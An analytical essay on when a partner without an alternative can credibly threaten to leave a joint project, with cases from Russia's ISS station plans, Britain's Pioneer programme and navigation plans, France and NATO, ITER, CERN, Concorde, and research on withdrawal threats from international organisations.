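Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, promised in April 2026 that Russia's planned orbital station would become "a fully-fledged, independent national station", according to OrissaPOST's *Russia to start building national orbital station in 2028*. It may become one after 2030, but until then Russia will be building it on the ISS, so Russia cannot leave the ISS without abandoning the place where the new station is being built.

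Under the polar plan, Russia would have assembled its station elsewhere and could have left the ISS whenever the new one was ready. The present plan is cheaper and more likely to succeed, but it makes a threat to leave before 2030 less credible. It also gives the other partners some influence over when Russia becomes independent. A Roscosmos official said the modules would detach once the ISS had sunk from just over 400 kilometres to about 300, with no fixed date (RIA Novosti, *Модули РОС будут отделены от МКС после затопления станции*, 2026). If the partners keep the ISS up until 2032, Russia will presumably have to wait or detach its modules at a higher altitude.

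A replacement of this kind also inherits the old project's faults. Scientific American reports that Nauka's cooling system leaks and needs repair before the separation. Two modified Progress cargo craft will have to maintain the new station's orbit and orientation. On the ISS, American gyroscopes do most of the work of controlling orientation.

In October 2026 Bakanov said that Energia was building the node module. This is stronger evidence of a plan than the models and drawings of 2022, but Russia could also use the module on the ISS if it stayed. The same is true of the Science and Power Module. Its hull was already in Energia's factory in 2021, but Russia had designed it for the ISS, to make the Russian segment less dependent on American power.

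### Crews, computers and a single launch pad

Russia does well on the staff test. According to *Russia Completes Repairs to Site 31, Next Cargo Launch on March 22* (2026), Moscow ran seven stations, the first in 1971, before it joined the ISS. Its cosmonauts now train partly in other countries for the foreign segments, which they would not need to do for a Russian station. Russian industry has less experience with some of the equipment. Zak notes that European companies supplied most of the critical computers for the Russian segment in the 1990s, so Russia would be developing a station's flight control system by itself for the first time.

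Russia's access to a launch site looked less secure after 27 November 2025, when the exhaust from a Soyuz taking off from Baikonur knocked a service platform into the trench below. The three people aboard reached the ISS safely, but this was the only working pad from which Russia could send people or cargo to the station. Russia leases Baikonur from Kazakhstan.

Workers repaired the pad by early March 2026, faster than many observers had expected, using a spare platform left over from plans made in the 1970s (*Baikonur Launch Pad restored, clearing path for Progress MS-33 ISS Mission*, 2026). The first crew to launch from it after the repair left on 14 July, according to Nieuws.nl's *Beschadigd lanceerplatform Bajkonoer weer in gebruik* (2026). The repair was good evidence of Russian competence. But while the pad was out of use, American and Japanese cargo craft could supply the ISS, and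 a Russian station would have had nobody else to rely on.

When Borisov spoke in July 2022, Russia had experienced crews and a launch site, but it failed the tests on notice, money, hardware and dates. The other partners could see most of this at the time. By late 2026 Russia has a budget and has started making hardware, and its planned dates are consistent with each other. The separation in 2030 will work only if Russia launches three modules on time in three successive years, and Luzin expects at least a pause in Russian crewed flight.

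### Why Russia could not simply move to China's station

China launched the second module of its Tiangong station two days before Borisov's announcement and finished the basic station that autumn, so some people assumed Russia could send its cosmonauts there.

The main obstacle was the orbit. Tiangong's orbit tilts about 41.5 degrees to the equator, and a rocket cannot fly straight into an orbit whose tilt is smaller than the latitude of its launch site. Baikonur lies at about 46 degrees north, and the sites inside Russia are further north still. A spacecraft can tilt its orbit after launch, but to do so by an angle θ it has to change its velocity by

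2v sin(θ/2)

where v is its speed. Soyuz craft usually go to 51.6 degrees, so they would have to turn by about 10 degrees. At 7.7 kilometres a second, this takes a change of about 1.3 kilometres a second, several times what a Soyuz can manage with its own fuel. Russia would have needed a more powerful rocket, a launch site further south or seats on Chinese spacecraft.

Seats on Chinese spacecraft would have kept a few cosmonauts flying, but only as China's guests. China had built Tiangong for crews of three and would have decided who came and what they did there. Russia could not have moved its own modules to the station. Roscosmos had also wanted a polar orbit to see more of Russia, and Tiangong passes over almost none of it. So even if China had been willing, Tiangong would have been a poor outside option for Russia, and it would not have given Russia an independent alternative.

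### British satellite navigation

In 2018 Britain announced an alternative to Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, but never built it. Britain had helped to pay for and build Galileo as a member of the EU. After Brexit, EU rules would shut it out of developing Galileo's encrypted service for governments and armed forces. Ministers replied that Britain could build its own system, and provided £92 million for a study.

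The UK government's *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK* (2020) reports that the UK Space Agency was to spend 18 months developing a conventional satellite system, and produced outline plans. The government ended the programme on 30 September 2020 and replaced it with one that would look for newer ideas and better value for money. The government admitted that Britain was still "entirely dependent on foreign systems".

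The EU could have predicted this. Estimates put the full cost at £3 billion to £5 billion, so the study money was a small fraction of what building the system would require. The UK Space Agency's *SBRI UK Global Navigation Satellite System* (2019) shows that in October 2019, more than a year after the announcement, the government was still inviting companies to carry out "early concept development" of receivers. Britain had skilled engineers, and a company there had built the navigation payloads for many of Galileo's satellites, but they had no approved system to build.

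Britain still left Galileo, because it was leaving the EU, and carried on using the open signals of Galileo and GPS. Its weak plan for an alternative was therefore not proof that it would stay. It has since returned to joint work on a small scale. According to the UK Space Agency's *Space PNT*, it has set aside €4.4 million to take part in Celeste, a European trial of ten navigation satellites in low orbits.

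### Pioneer and Horizon Europe

The British government prepared its next alternative more carefully. Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, with a budget of €95.5 billion. Britain had agreed to join it as an associate, a non-member country that pays in and competes for grants. The EU then delayed Britain's entry because of a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland, according to ARY News' *Britain unveils research funding programme*.

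In April 2023, with talks under way again, the UK government published *Global Science for Global Good*, its plan for a programme called Pioneer. If Britain could not join Horizon on "fair and appropriate terms", it would invest about £14.6 billion in Pioneer by the end of the 2027–28 financial year, as much as it would have paid to be in Horizon from the start. Britain was already outside Horizon, so it was threatening to stay out and had no notice of withdrawal to give. The government also said plainly that it would rather join.

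Pioneer was still a draft, but part of it was already running. While Britain waited, the government had funded grants that British researchers won from Horizon but could not collect. UKRO's *Pioneer Prospectus and Important Milestone for Horizon Europe Guarantee Fund* reports that these awards had passed £1 billion. The universities, funding agencies and researchers it needed already existed. Redirecting research grants is much quicker than designing and launching satellites, so if the talks had failed, Britain could have started Pioneer soon afterwards.

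Like the Russian station, Pioneer relied partly on the project it was meant to replace. The funding was easy to replace, because Britain expected to pay more into Horizon than it got back. The government calculated that British scientists could receive over £3 billion more from Pioneer. But many of them wanted to keep working with colleagues across Europe, so Pioneer would have paid for them to take part in Horizon projects as outsiders until March 2025.

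British scientists' strong support for joining also weakened the threat. The Royal Society (2023) called a back-up plan prudent but welcomed the government's commitment to association. Science|Business' *Plan P* (2023) found the scientific establishment "still firmly in favour of joining". Unlike a leader with tied hands, ministers would therefore have been criticised at home for carrying out their threat and praised for dropping it.

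### Did Pioneer win better terms?

Britain joined Horizon Europe on 7 September 2023. It paid nothing for the years it had missed, and its contributions began in January 2024. According to the government's statement, reproduced in Medical Plastics News' *UK joins Horizon Europe under a new deal*, Britain would also receive automatic compensation if its researchers won significantly less than it paid in, a protection the original terms did not include. *UK re-joins Horizon project in boost for UK science services industry* reports that disagreement over payments for the missed years had held up the talks, and puts Britain's contribution at £2.2 billion a year.

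Pioneer may have helped, because the EU stood to lose a net contributor whose government had the money for an alternative and was already spending some of it. Britain did stay out of one part of the package, the Euratom research programme on nuclear energy. The science secretary told parliament that the government had listened to the fusion industry and would put £650 million into British fusion programmes instead (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 7th September 2023* (2023)). So staying out was a real possibility where Britain's own programme was strong.

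The settlement over Northern Ireland in February 2023 probably mattered more than Pioneer. It removed the reason for Britain's exclusion, and the president of the European Commission had said that work on association could start once the settlement was in place. The EU also gave up little by waiving payments for years in which Britain had received no benefits. The claim that Britain got improved terms comes mainly from the British government, which negotiated them. Most likely, the settlement got Britain in and Pioneer helped somewhat with the price, but nothing published at the time separates the two effects.

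### France leaves NATO's command in 1966

France had built its alternative before it left NATO's integrated military command. In September 1958 President Charles de Gaulle asked the United States and Britain to share the direction of Western strategy with France, but they did not agree. France took its Mediterranean fleet out of NATO's command in 1959 and its Atlantic fleet in 1963. Meanwhile, it tested an atomic bomb in February 1960, and its Mirage IV bombers began carrying nuclear weapons in 1964.

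On 7 March 1966 de Gaulle wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that France would stop taking part in NATO's integrated command and no longer place its forces at NATO's disposal. His government then set a date of 1 July 1966 for French forces to leave the command and a deadline of 1 April 1967 for foreign troops and headquarters to leave France, and both departures happened on time.

France would have passed all six tests. Before it left, it had given written notice with dates, paid for its bombers, trained its crews, taken control of its own bases and put the force into service. It was still not fully independent, because its Mirage bombers needed American-built tankers to reach targets deep in the Soviet Union, although France had bought the tankers and flew them itself. De Gaulle also left only the part of the joint project that France could replace and stayed in the alliance, so the other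 members still had a duty to help defend France.

France had a good alternative, but Schmidt found in *Damaged Relations* that the other NATO members still reacted angrily and tried to punish it when it withdrew from the agreement on the status of allied forces as part of the same break, even though they had known what it intended. Schmidt also compared 222 occasions between 1945 and 2010 on which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty and left alone. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that state, while countries outside the treaty showed no similar reaction. The effect was larger for more prominent exits, and it spread to other subjects when the treaty concerned security or trade. A partner's outside option is therefore worth somewhat less than the replacement itself, because by leaving, the partner may also lose some of the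 others' cooperation elsewhere.

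## Why some partners leave with nothing to replace the project

France had a working nuclear force when it left NATO's command, but other countries have left joint projects without a replacement. The United States left ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, in the late 1990s with no comparable machine of its own. Spain gave up its membership of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in the late 1960s, when it had nothing like CERN's accelerators. The United States and Spain both rejoined years later.

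The argument that a partner with no alternative must be bluffing focuses on what the partner would lose, but leaving also saves the partner its contributions. If it pays 20 a year into a project and values the results at 15, it is better off with no project at all, so premise 1 of the argument is false. Premise 2, that a partner does not do what leaves it worse off, can fail because a government is not one person. A minister or a parliament may get the savings while somebody else bears the loss.

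### The United States and ITER

In the 1990s the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia were jointly designing ITER, an experiment to test whether fusion could work as a source of energy. A country that left would lose its part in the experiment, and the United States had nothing to replace it with. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) reports that Congress cut the fusion budget by about 40% in 1995, which ended work on a planned American machine. That left the country with two medium-sized reactors and a programme as small as in the early 1970s.

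But Congress did not expect to need the results soon. In the 1980s the energy department had said that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, and Congress later stopped setting target dates. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $1 billion benefit 50 years from now is worth about $87 million today.

Leaving would save the United States money at once. The House Appropriations Committee had provided $55.4 million for the last year of design work, and the United States would also avoid paying a share of the construction cost, which had grown beyond $8 billion by 1998, according to the American Institute of Physics.

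The executive branch wanted to stay in ITER, but Congress controlled the money and wanted to leave. The design agreement expired on 21 July 1998 after the United States failed to sign an extension. AIP's *ITER* (1998) reported that on 22 September the new energy secretary, Bill Richardson, signed up for one more year after talks with the congressman in charge of the Energy Department's budget in the House. That day James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House science committee, accused the department of breaking a promise not to sign without Congress's agreement and called the reactor "unaffordable". Congress then ordered the department out of ITER and gave it only enough money to close down its part of the work.

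The United States broke no commitment by declining to renew its participation. The House Appropriations Committee had stated the year before that no obligation existed beyond the 1998 payment. In 1992, six years before the exit, the same committee had called ITER a model of successful partnership and expected the United States to remain a full partner. Republicans then won control of Congress and set out to reduce federal spending. Over those years the country became more willing to leave ITER even though its alternatives had got worse, partly because of Congress's cuts.

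The other partners redesigned ITER, and the estimated cost fell to about $5 billion. On 30 January 2003, Bush announced that the United States would rejoin the project (*Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration*, 2003). The United States expected to pay about 10% of the construction cost, or $500 million over eight years (Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration*, 2003). There is no sign that the others charged it anything for its absence. They had not yet chosen a site or begun to build, so the United States returned in time to negotiate over the site and construction.

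Congress doesn't deserve credit for bringing the price down by leaving, because the appropriators were already discussing a cheaper version, "ITER-Lite", in the summer of 1998, and all the partners were worried about the cost. But the United States did skip the years of redesign and return to a project that was expected to cost half as much. The new estimate was also much too low. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*, the United States contributed more than $2.9 billion between 2007 and 2023, after adjusting for inflation, and the reactor will not be fully operational until 2039. Whether or not the United States was right to leave, the doubts in 1998 about cost and delay were well founded.

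### Spain and CERN

Spain joined CERN in 1961 and soon had trouble paying. If it left, it would lose its place in Europe's main particle physics laboratory, and it had no prospect of building one of its own. But it would save an annual contribution that was rising because CERN was expanding.

Spain tried for years to reduce its payments to CERN. CERN's *Spain quits* records that CERN cut Spain's contributions by 50% in 1964, 35% in 1965 and 20% in 1966, at the Spanish government's request. In September 1966 the government asked for another reduction, of 35% from 1967, and CERN's finance committee refused. Spain later gave notice of withdrawal, then asked the CERN Council in 1968 to suspend the notice while it looked for a way to stay. On 2 June 1969 it wrote that it had found none and that its withdrawal would take effect retroactively from 31 December 1968.

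Spain was prepared to leave if it did not get its terms, though until that letter arrived there was plenty to suggest it was bluffing. It had no alternative, and it had won some of the concessions it asked for. It had also suspended its notice, but this turned out to be weak evidence that it would stay.

Francisco Franco's dictatorship made the decision to leave, and it faced little political risk from disappointing physicists. Spain applied to return in 1982, by then a democracy. The cost had also become easier to predict, because CERN's budget was due to stay flat in real terms for four years, as Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reported. Spain became a member again in 1983.

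It is unclear what Spain paid to rejoin. When it first applied, the members had expected it to make a special contribution (CERN's *Spain joins*), and in 1982 CERN's leaders negotiated new conditions. Spain probably lost more from its 14 years outside. CERN's *Spain rejoins* calls the return a "renaissance" for high-energy physics in the country, which suggests how far the field had declined, though CERN has an interest in presenting membership as beneficial.

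### Eleven days in Austria

On 7 May 2009 the Austrian science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that Austria would leave CERN after 50 years. The timing was bad for Austrian physicists because CERN's new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, was due to start experiments that autumn. Austria had helped pay for it and would have been an outsider just as the results began to arrive. Leaving would also have caused difficulties for some Austrians working at CERN on temporary contracts.

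Hahn would have saved €16 million a year by leaving CERN, according to Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009), or €20 million, according to an AFP report, *Austria to pull out of European CERN institute* (2009). CERN took about 70% of Austria's budget for international research of this kind, and Hahn wanted to spend the money on other European projects. He called the exit a "pause" and hoped for a new kind of cooperation, pointing out that some 30 countries worked with CERN without being members. So he had an outside option in mind, though scientists warned that it would make Austrians "second-class" citizens at the laboratory, according to *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out* (Banks, 2009).

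More than 30,000 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a petition against the decision, and CERN's director-general wrote to the chancellor, Werner Faymann (CERN). On 18 May, eleven days after the announcement, Faymann overruled Hahn at a joint press conference (Spiegel and Ellmeier, 2009, in *Hahn's False Move*). Because Austria had not left, it did not have to pay to rejoin.

Hahn does not seem to have been bluffing. He asked CERN for nothing, and he had plans for the money. Leaving made sense for him because the savings would go to his own budget, while the losses fell mostly on physicists and on the country's reputation. Faymann, who led the other party in the coalition, had to weigh the protests but had less to gain from a larger science budget. Austria stayed, but having no other accelerator had not deterred Hahn from trying to leave.

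Richardson and Hahn were overruled in opposite directions. The people with the final say in Washington were trying to cut spending, while the chancellor in Vienna had 30,000 signatures against him. When a partner threatens to leave, it is therefore useful to ask who could still reverse the threat and whether that person would feel the loss.

### Britain and Concorde

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. The UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1963) sets out the terms in seven short articles. The two countries would share the work, the spending and the proceeds equally, and there was no provision for either country to leave.

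In 1964 Britain had no other supersonic airliner, and many ministers no longer wanted one. If it left, it would lose the technology, some jobs and much French goodwill, but it would save half of a bill that was growing quickly. The two governments had expected to spend £150 million to £170 million on development, but by June 1964 a briefing for the prime minister put the cost at £275 million or more (The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister* (1964), whose transcript has "billion", evidently a slip). The Conservative cabinet decided that month that, for political reasons, it could not withdraw, and that it would review the project again later in the year.

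Labour won the election in October. Ten days after taking office, the new government announced that it wanted to "re-examine urgently" the project. It meant to cancel it, according to *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), a history based on the government's own files. The French were furious. In November, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, France's choice appeared to be "abdication" or building the aircraft alone. Roy Jenkins, the British aviation minister, offered his colleagues several ways out, including breaking the treaty, building only two prototypes, and persuading France to settle for a £3 million research programme. The most senior official in his ministry told him that the government had given a textbook example of how not to cancel a project.

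Britain stayed in the Concorde project because of its treaty with France. Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A Treaty too Far?*, describe how ministers found they had inherited a full international treaty rather than a commercial contract, so France might be able to claim heavy damages if Britain cancelled. Their advisers argued that cancelling would probably cost more than carrying on. On 20 January 1965 Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, told parliament that Britain still had doubts but would stand by its obligations.

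Britain went on trying to leave for nine more years after it retreated, which suggests that its announcement was not a bluff. Its lawyers thought it could get out safely only if both governments agreed that circumstances had fundamentally changed. In July 1970 the attorney-general in a new Conservative government warned that the International Court might award damages of £40 million to £230 million. The prime minister, Edward Heath, was also negotiating Britain's entry into the European Economic Community and did not want to quarrel with France. By early 1974, after the airlines had lost interest, a joint committee of British and French officials concluded that circumstances had changed. Labour was back in office, and that June Harold Wilson asked the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, whether France would agree to cancel if Britain requested it, but Chirac refused.

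Britain could not leave the project, but it could refuse to do more than the treaty required. In July 1974 Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing agreed to finish the 16 aircraft already under way and build no more, although the French had wanted 19.

Staying may have been a mistake. Sakade argues in *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* that continuing cost Britain more than the penalty for leaving would have. The programme cost British taxpayers about £880 million, far more than the highest estimate of damages. But Britain had already spent much of that by 1970, so the comparison is fairer for 1964, when it could still have avoided nearly all of it. At that time, Britain's half of the bill was estimated at less than £140 million, and damages as large as lawyers later feared could have cancelled out the saving. Ministers were probably reasonable to stay given those estimates, which turned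 out to be too low by a factor of about six, partly because of inflation and repeated design changes.

### The price of leaving ITER after 2006

The treaty for building ITER deals with exit much more fully than the agreements that governed Concorde and the space station. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) includes the complete text, with its withdrawal article.

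| | Concorde, 1962 | International Space Station, 1998 | ITER, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a partner can give notice | No provision | At any time | After ten years, but never for the host, which is Euratom, the European nuclear community |
| When the exit takes effect | No provision | At least one year after notice | At the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice |
| What the leaver still owes | No provision, so British ministers feared damages | Terms to negotiate after notice | Its share of construction, and of decommissioning if it leaves while ITER is operating |

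A member that leaves ITER during construction saves very little, because it still owes its full share of the building cost. If the same rule had applied to the United States in 1998, Congress would have had much less reason to pull the country out. But ITER was then only a design, and Congress would probably have refused such a rule before it knew the price.

The agreement also limits the harm a departure can do. Members must give the others permanent licences to the technology they develop for the project, and to the confidential know-how needed to build and repair the parts they supply. Nothing similar protects the space station's other partners if Russia leaves. A state that wants to join ITER needs the unanimous consent of the existing members, who can set conditions, so if the United States left again, it could not count on returning as easily as it did in 2003.

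The agreement is worded more strongly than it can be enforced. Members settle disputes by consultation and mediation, and can go to arbitration only if everyone involved agrees. If a parliament no longer wanted to pay, the other members could have a good legal claim but no court to take it to. Britain had no exit clause in 1964, but it stayed largely because it believed that France could sue. Fear of being taken to court, or of a quarrel harming other negotiations, may do more to keep a partner in a project than a detailed article on withdrawal.

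### When having no alternative is weak evidence of a bluff

The four cases were chosen because the partner's lack of an alternative did not settle the outcome, so they cannot show how common such exits are. They do help identify circumstances in which it is unreliable to argue that a partner with no alternative is bluffing.

One reason is that the partner places little value on what the project produces. The others cannot see this directly, but they can see how the partner treats the subject at home. Congress cut funding for American fusion research before the United States left ITER. Such a cut is better read as a warning, because a country that will not pay for its own research in a field may not pay for a joint project either. Under the bluff argument, the cut would be reassuring, because it leaves the partner with a worse alternative. Repeated requests for a discount, like Spain's, are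 also a sign that a partner places little value on the project, although a partner that values it highly may haggle too.

The timing of gains and losses matters too. When the United States and Spain left, they stopped paying immediately, while the scientific results they gave up were years away and might have come under a different government. Austria and Britain, which stayed, would have felt the loss immediately. Austria would have lost access to a machine that was about to start working, and Britain would have faced a crisis with France in return for savings spread over a decade.

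A change of government can also make a reliable partner want to leave, even if its alternatives have not changed. The new leaders did not choose the project, so they can criticise it without embarrassment. A partner's past patience is therefore weaker evidence that it will stay after an election, although the new government still inherits the old one's treaties, as Labour found.

Finally, a partner may expect the others to let it back in. Suppose it pays 20 a year and expects to be away for five years, which saves it 100. If it would miss results worth 60 and pay 20 to rejoin, it gains 20 by leaving, even if leaving for good would be a disaster. Hahn's "pause" was a plan of this kind. The expectation is often reasonable because about half of the countries that leave international organisations return, and the remaining members usually want the money. Those members can make a pause less attractive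 by saying in advance what readmission would cost, but they may struggle to insist on the price when a large contributor asks to come back.

Russia's position in July 2022 was only partly like this. Borisov said the station had little more to offer, and Rogozin had said Russia would struggle to pay for two stations. But Russia would have lost its crewed flights as soon as it left, Putin was still in charge, and a partner that left after 2024 could hardly plan to return to a station due to close in 2030. Russia's lack of an alternative was therefore better evidence that it would stay than the United States' lack of one had been in 1998.

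## How often threats to leave are carried out, and what they win

The exits from ITER and CERN show that a partner with no alternative sometimes leaves, but not how often. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that countries carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave international organisations. This is weak evidence for ignoring such threats, because countries dropped some of them after the other members gave way, and the figure covers countries with good alternatives as well as countries with none.

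### A century of withdrawals

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched Factiva, a database of news reports, for cases of countries leaving international organisations, and added material from the organisations' archives, websites and staff. They counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and 101 suspensions of members. According to Good Authority, 127 countries have withdrawn from at least one organisation, but only 90 of the 534 organisations in the data have had a member withdraw. Almost 80% of the suspended countries later returned, compared with about half of those that withdrew.

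An organisation needed at least three member states, a founding treaty and its own secretariat to be included. CERN qualifies, but the ISS does not, because its partners run it through their space agencies and have no independent secretariat. The data therefore come from bodies that mostly set rules, hold meetings and spend members' contributions.

In about two-thirds of the withdrawals, the country was trying to negotiate a change. These countries were bargaining and still left, so a demand attached to a threat is weak evidence that the country is bluffing.

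### Where the 90% comes from

The policy brief of March 2026 introduces the 90% figure with the words "by some calculations" and cites four pages of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Exit from international organizations* (2025), which has a section on withdrawal threats. In a December 2025 interview, Khan's *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*, Vabulas said that countries that threaten to withdraw stay 80% of the time. Neither the brief nor the interview gives the number of threats behind its figure. If the interview figure is right, 20% of threats end in exit, twice the share implied by the brief.

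Without the total number of threats, the estimate is also hard to check against the count of withdrawals. If all 387 withdrawals had begun as threats and countries carried out only one threat in ten, there would have been 3,870 threats since 1914, or about 36 a year. That is possible, but many countries may have left without threatening first, or the estimate may cover a smaller set of cases.

The ratio is very different for regional organisations. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats to leave such organisations since 1945 and more than 50 exits. According to a conference abstract by Tverskoi, the data cover 73 organisations up to 2022. Members carried out roughly 40% of their threats if every exit followed a recorded threat, and a smaller share if some left without warning.

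| Source | What it covers | Threats that ended in exit |
|---|---|---|
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026 brief | International organisations | About 10% |
| Vabulas, interviewed by Khan | International organisations | About 20% |
| Panke and colleagues | Regional organisations since 1945 | Roughly 40% at most |

Part of the gap may come from differences in how the studies define a threat. Vabulas counts an announced exit as a threat until the waiting period is over. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court, and in December she still classed this as a threat. Her category can therefore include both campaign speeches and formal notices, although a country that has given notice is presumably much more likely to leave.

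The share of threats that are carried out also depends on when the counting stops. The United States announced during Donald Trump's first term that it would leave the World Health Organization, then revoked the decision before it took effect. Somebody counting in 2022 would have recorded an empty threat, but the United States has since left.

### What predicts an exit

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a country is more likely to withdraw when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, which they measure mainly by its votes at the United Nations. Such a country has more to complain about and fewer allies for changing the rules from inside. Countries that are losing power are also more likely to leave. They expect to have less bargaining power later, so they have reason to use it now.

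Several popular explanations for withdrawal have less support. Countries with populist leaders complain more about international organisations but don't leave them at a higher rate, and nationalism doesn't consistently lead to withdrawal either. Countries are no more likely to withdraw as they become more closely tied to the world economy. Researchers disagree about whether members are more likely to leave organisations with more authority. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites one study that found more withdrawals from such organisations and another that found no relationship.

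Russia would have seemed likely to leave the ISS in 2022 based on both main predictors. Its invasion of Ukraine had set it against the other partners, and its space industry was in decline. It stayed. One case does not refute a statistical pattern, but the predictors do not account for Russia's lack of another station, which seemed the most important fact at the time.

None of these studies measures whether a country had an independent alternative, so the claim that a partner without one is less likely to carry out its threat has not been tested directly. The overall rate can't settle the question, because it could be the same whether or not having an alternative makes a difference. Suppose that countries make 100 threats and carry out 10, and that 20 of the 100 come from countries with an alternative. If those countries account for six of the exits, they carry out 30% of their threats and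 the rest carry out 5%. If they account for only two, both groups carry out 10%. To test the claim, researchers would have to go back through the threats and record what each country could have used instead.

The closest evidence is about what happens to countries after they leave international organisations. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that investors see them as riskier, other states become less likely to sign treaties with them, and they have a lower chance of election to the UN Security Council. But countries that left economic organisations suffered little material loss on average. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had expected this, partly because countries choose to leave when they can bear the consequences and can find substitutes for what they give up. If that is right, we can learn little from past withdrawals about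 what would happen to a partner that has no substitute.

Some countries are willing to leave the International Criminal Court without an alternative to it. South Africa, The Gambia, Kenya and Burundi all threatened to leave, but only Burundi did, in 2017, after the court began looking into abuses there. Vabulas says that countries that do leave are often trying to escape accountability. A government in that position does not want another court, so from its point of view, premise 1 of the bluff argument, that the partner would be worse off outside, is false.

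### The Universal Postal Union

Threats can win something even if countries seldom carry them out. In 2023 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas published an article on when threats to withdraw achieve reform, and in a later brief they called the conditions "quite nuanced". Their best-known examples are all American. Trump threatened to leave NATO, the Universal Postal Union and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and he got a new agreement to replace NAFTA. The postal threat is the clearest of the three because it had a specific demand, a deadline and a recorded vote.

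The Universal Postal Union, which has 192 members, sets the fees that postal services pay each other for delivering mail from abroad. The fees for packages from China were so low that, according to Navarro's *The Trump Guide to Diplomacy*, it cost less to send a small package to New York from Shanghai than from Chicago. On 17 October 2018, according to Lawfare, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the union, which many observers took as another move in his trade dispute with China. The notice period gave the members a year to find a solution. At a meeting in Geneva on 25 September 2019, they unanimously agreed to reform the fees, and the United States stayed.

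Peter Navarro worked on the reform in the White House, so he had every reason to call it a triumph. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supports tying threats to specific demands, and its *A U.S. Victory at the Universal Postal Union* treats the reform as proof that this policy gets results for the United States. *Successes & Messes*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, calls the postal deal one of Trump's more successful trade initiatives and an effective use of a threat. This judgement carries more weight because the programme also lists trade threats by Trump that went badly.

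This demand was easier to meet than most. The members could meet it with one vote on fees, and other countries that received a lot of cheap packages stood to gain from the same reform, so the threat gave them a chance to get something they may have wanted anyway. The United States also had a tolerable alternative because it could have arranged deliveries with other countries one by one. That would have been a nuisance, but few postal services would have wanted to lose access to American customers. Although the threat worked, the case does not show that one would work for a partner with no alternative.

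### When threats fail or change something else

In a 1959 dispute over quotas, the International Whaling Commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan dropped their threats to leave. The Netherlands left anyway, then returned in 1962 after further reforms. In 1982 the commission agreed to stop commercial whaling. Canada left that year, and Japan announced its exit in 2018 after many failed attempts to negotiate. The members could raise a quota to keep a whaling country in, but it was much harder to soften a ban without giving it up.

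Panke and colleagues used exploratory case studies to examine what regional organisations did after members threatened to leave or left. The more pressure a threat or exit created, the more it influenced whether the organisation changed, but the outcome also depended on outside events and on what the powerful members wanted. The changes often made the organisation stronger, but a member that threatened to leave because it had too many obligations would hardly count that as a win. Studies that measure only whether reform followed a threat can therefore overstate what the threatening country gained. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also caution that exit alone rarely leads to deep changes.

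### Rewards from voters

A threat that wins nothing abroad can still be worth making if voters like it. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports four survey experiments run in the United States during Trump's first term. In one part, the researchers told people that international organisations are useful but sometimes fall short, then asked whether the country should stay in them. About 65% leaned towards staying and 35% towards leaving. Only 9% said it should definitely leave.

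In one experiment, people saw pairs of invented candidates for the 2028 presidential election, whose policies and backgrounds varied at random. Candidates who wanted to leave imperfect organisations gained support among Republicans and lost it among Democrats. In other experiments, support for leaving rose when a politician said leaving would serve the national interest, mainly because independents changed their minds. American governments have long used this kind of argument. Since 1919, more than 90% of the justifications for American withdrawals and threats to withdraw have appealed to costs, security, sovereignty or the harms of globalisation.

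These results help explain why a politician might threaten to leave an organisation that most voters want to stay in. The threat can win approval from the voters he needs, even if he doesn't leave. According to the paper, he might lose approval if he backs down after calling an exit vital to the country, but it did not test this. It also cites a study in which a president who said that backing down was in America's interest lost no approval. The findings come from one country in a polarised period, and they are weak evidence about a government like Russia's, which does not depend on winning elections.

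### Why one in ten is not the risk of refusing

Partners deciding whether to refuse a demand need to know how often threats end in exit after a refusal. The published rates also include threats that succeeded. Suppose countries make 100 threats, 10 end in exit, and no country leaves after getting a concession. The exit rate after a refusal is then higher than 10%, because the 10 exits all come from the smaller group of threats that were refused.

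| Threats that win a concession | Threats that the others refuse | Exits | Share of refused threats that end in exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| 70 | 30 | 10 | 33% |

The same 10% is therefore consistent with very different risks. Nobody has published the number of concessions, which is needed to tell which row is closest to the truth.

In the example based on Schneider and Cederman's model, the reluctant governments also carried out 10% of their threats, five out of 50. But the other governments had resisted only 25 of those threats, so resisting led to an exit one time in five.

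Private threats don't appear in Factiva unless somebody leaks them. A minister who tells his counterparts behind closed doors that his country may leave is not trying to impress voters, so he may be more serious than a politician who says the same at a rally. If the other countries quietly give way, the data won't include a threat that worked. Data on public threats may therefore understate both how often countries mean what they say and how often their threats win concessions.

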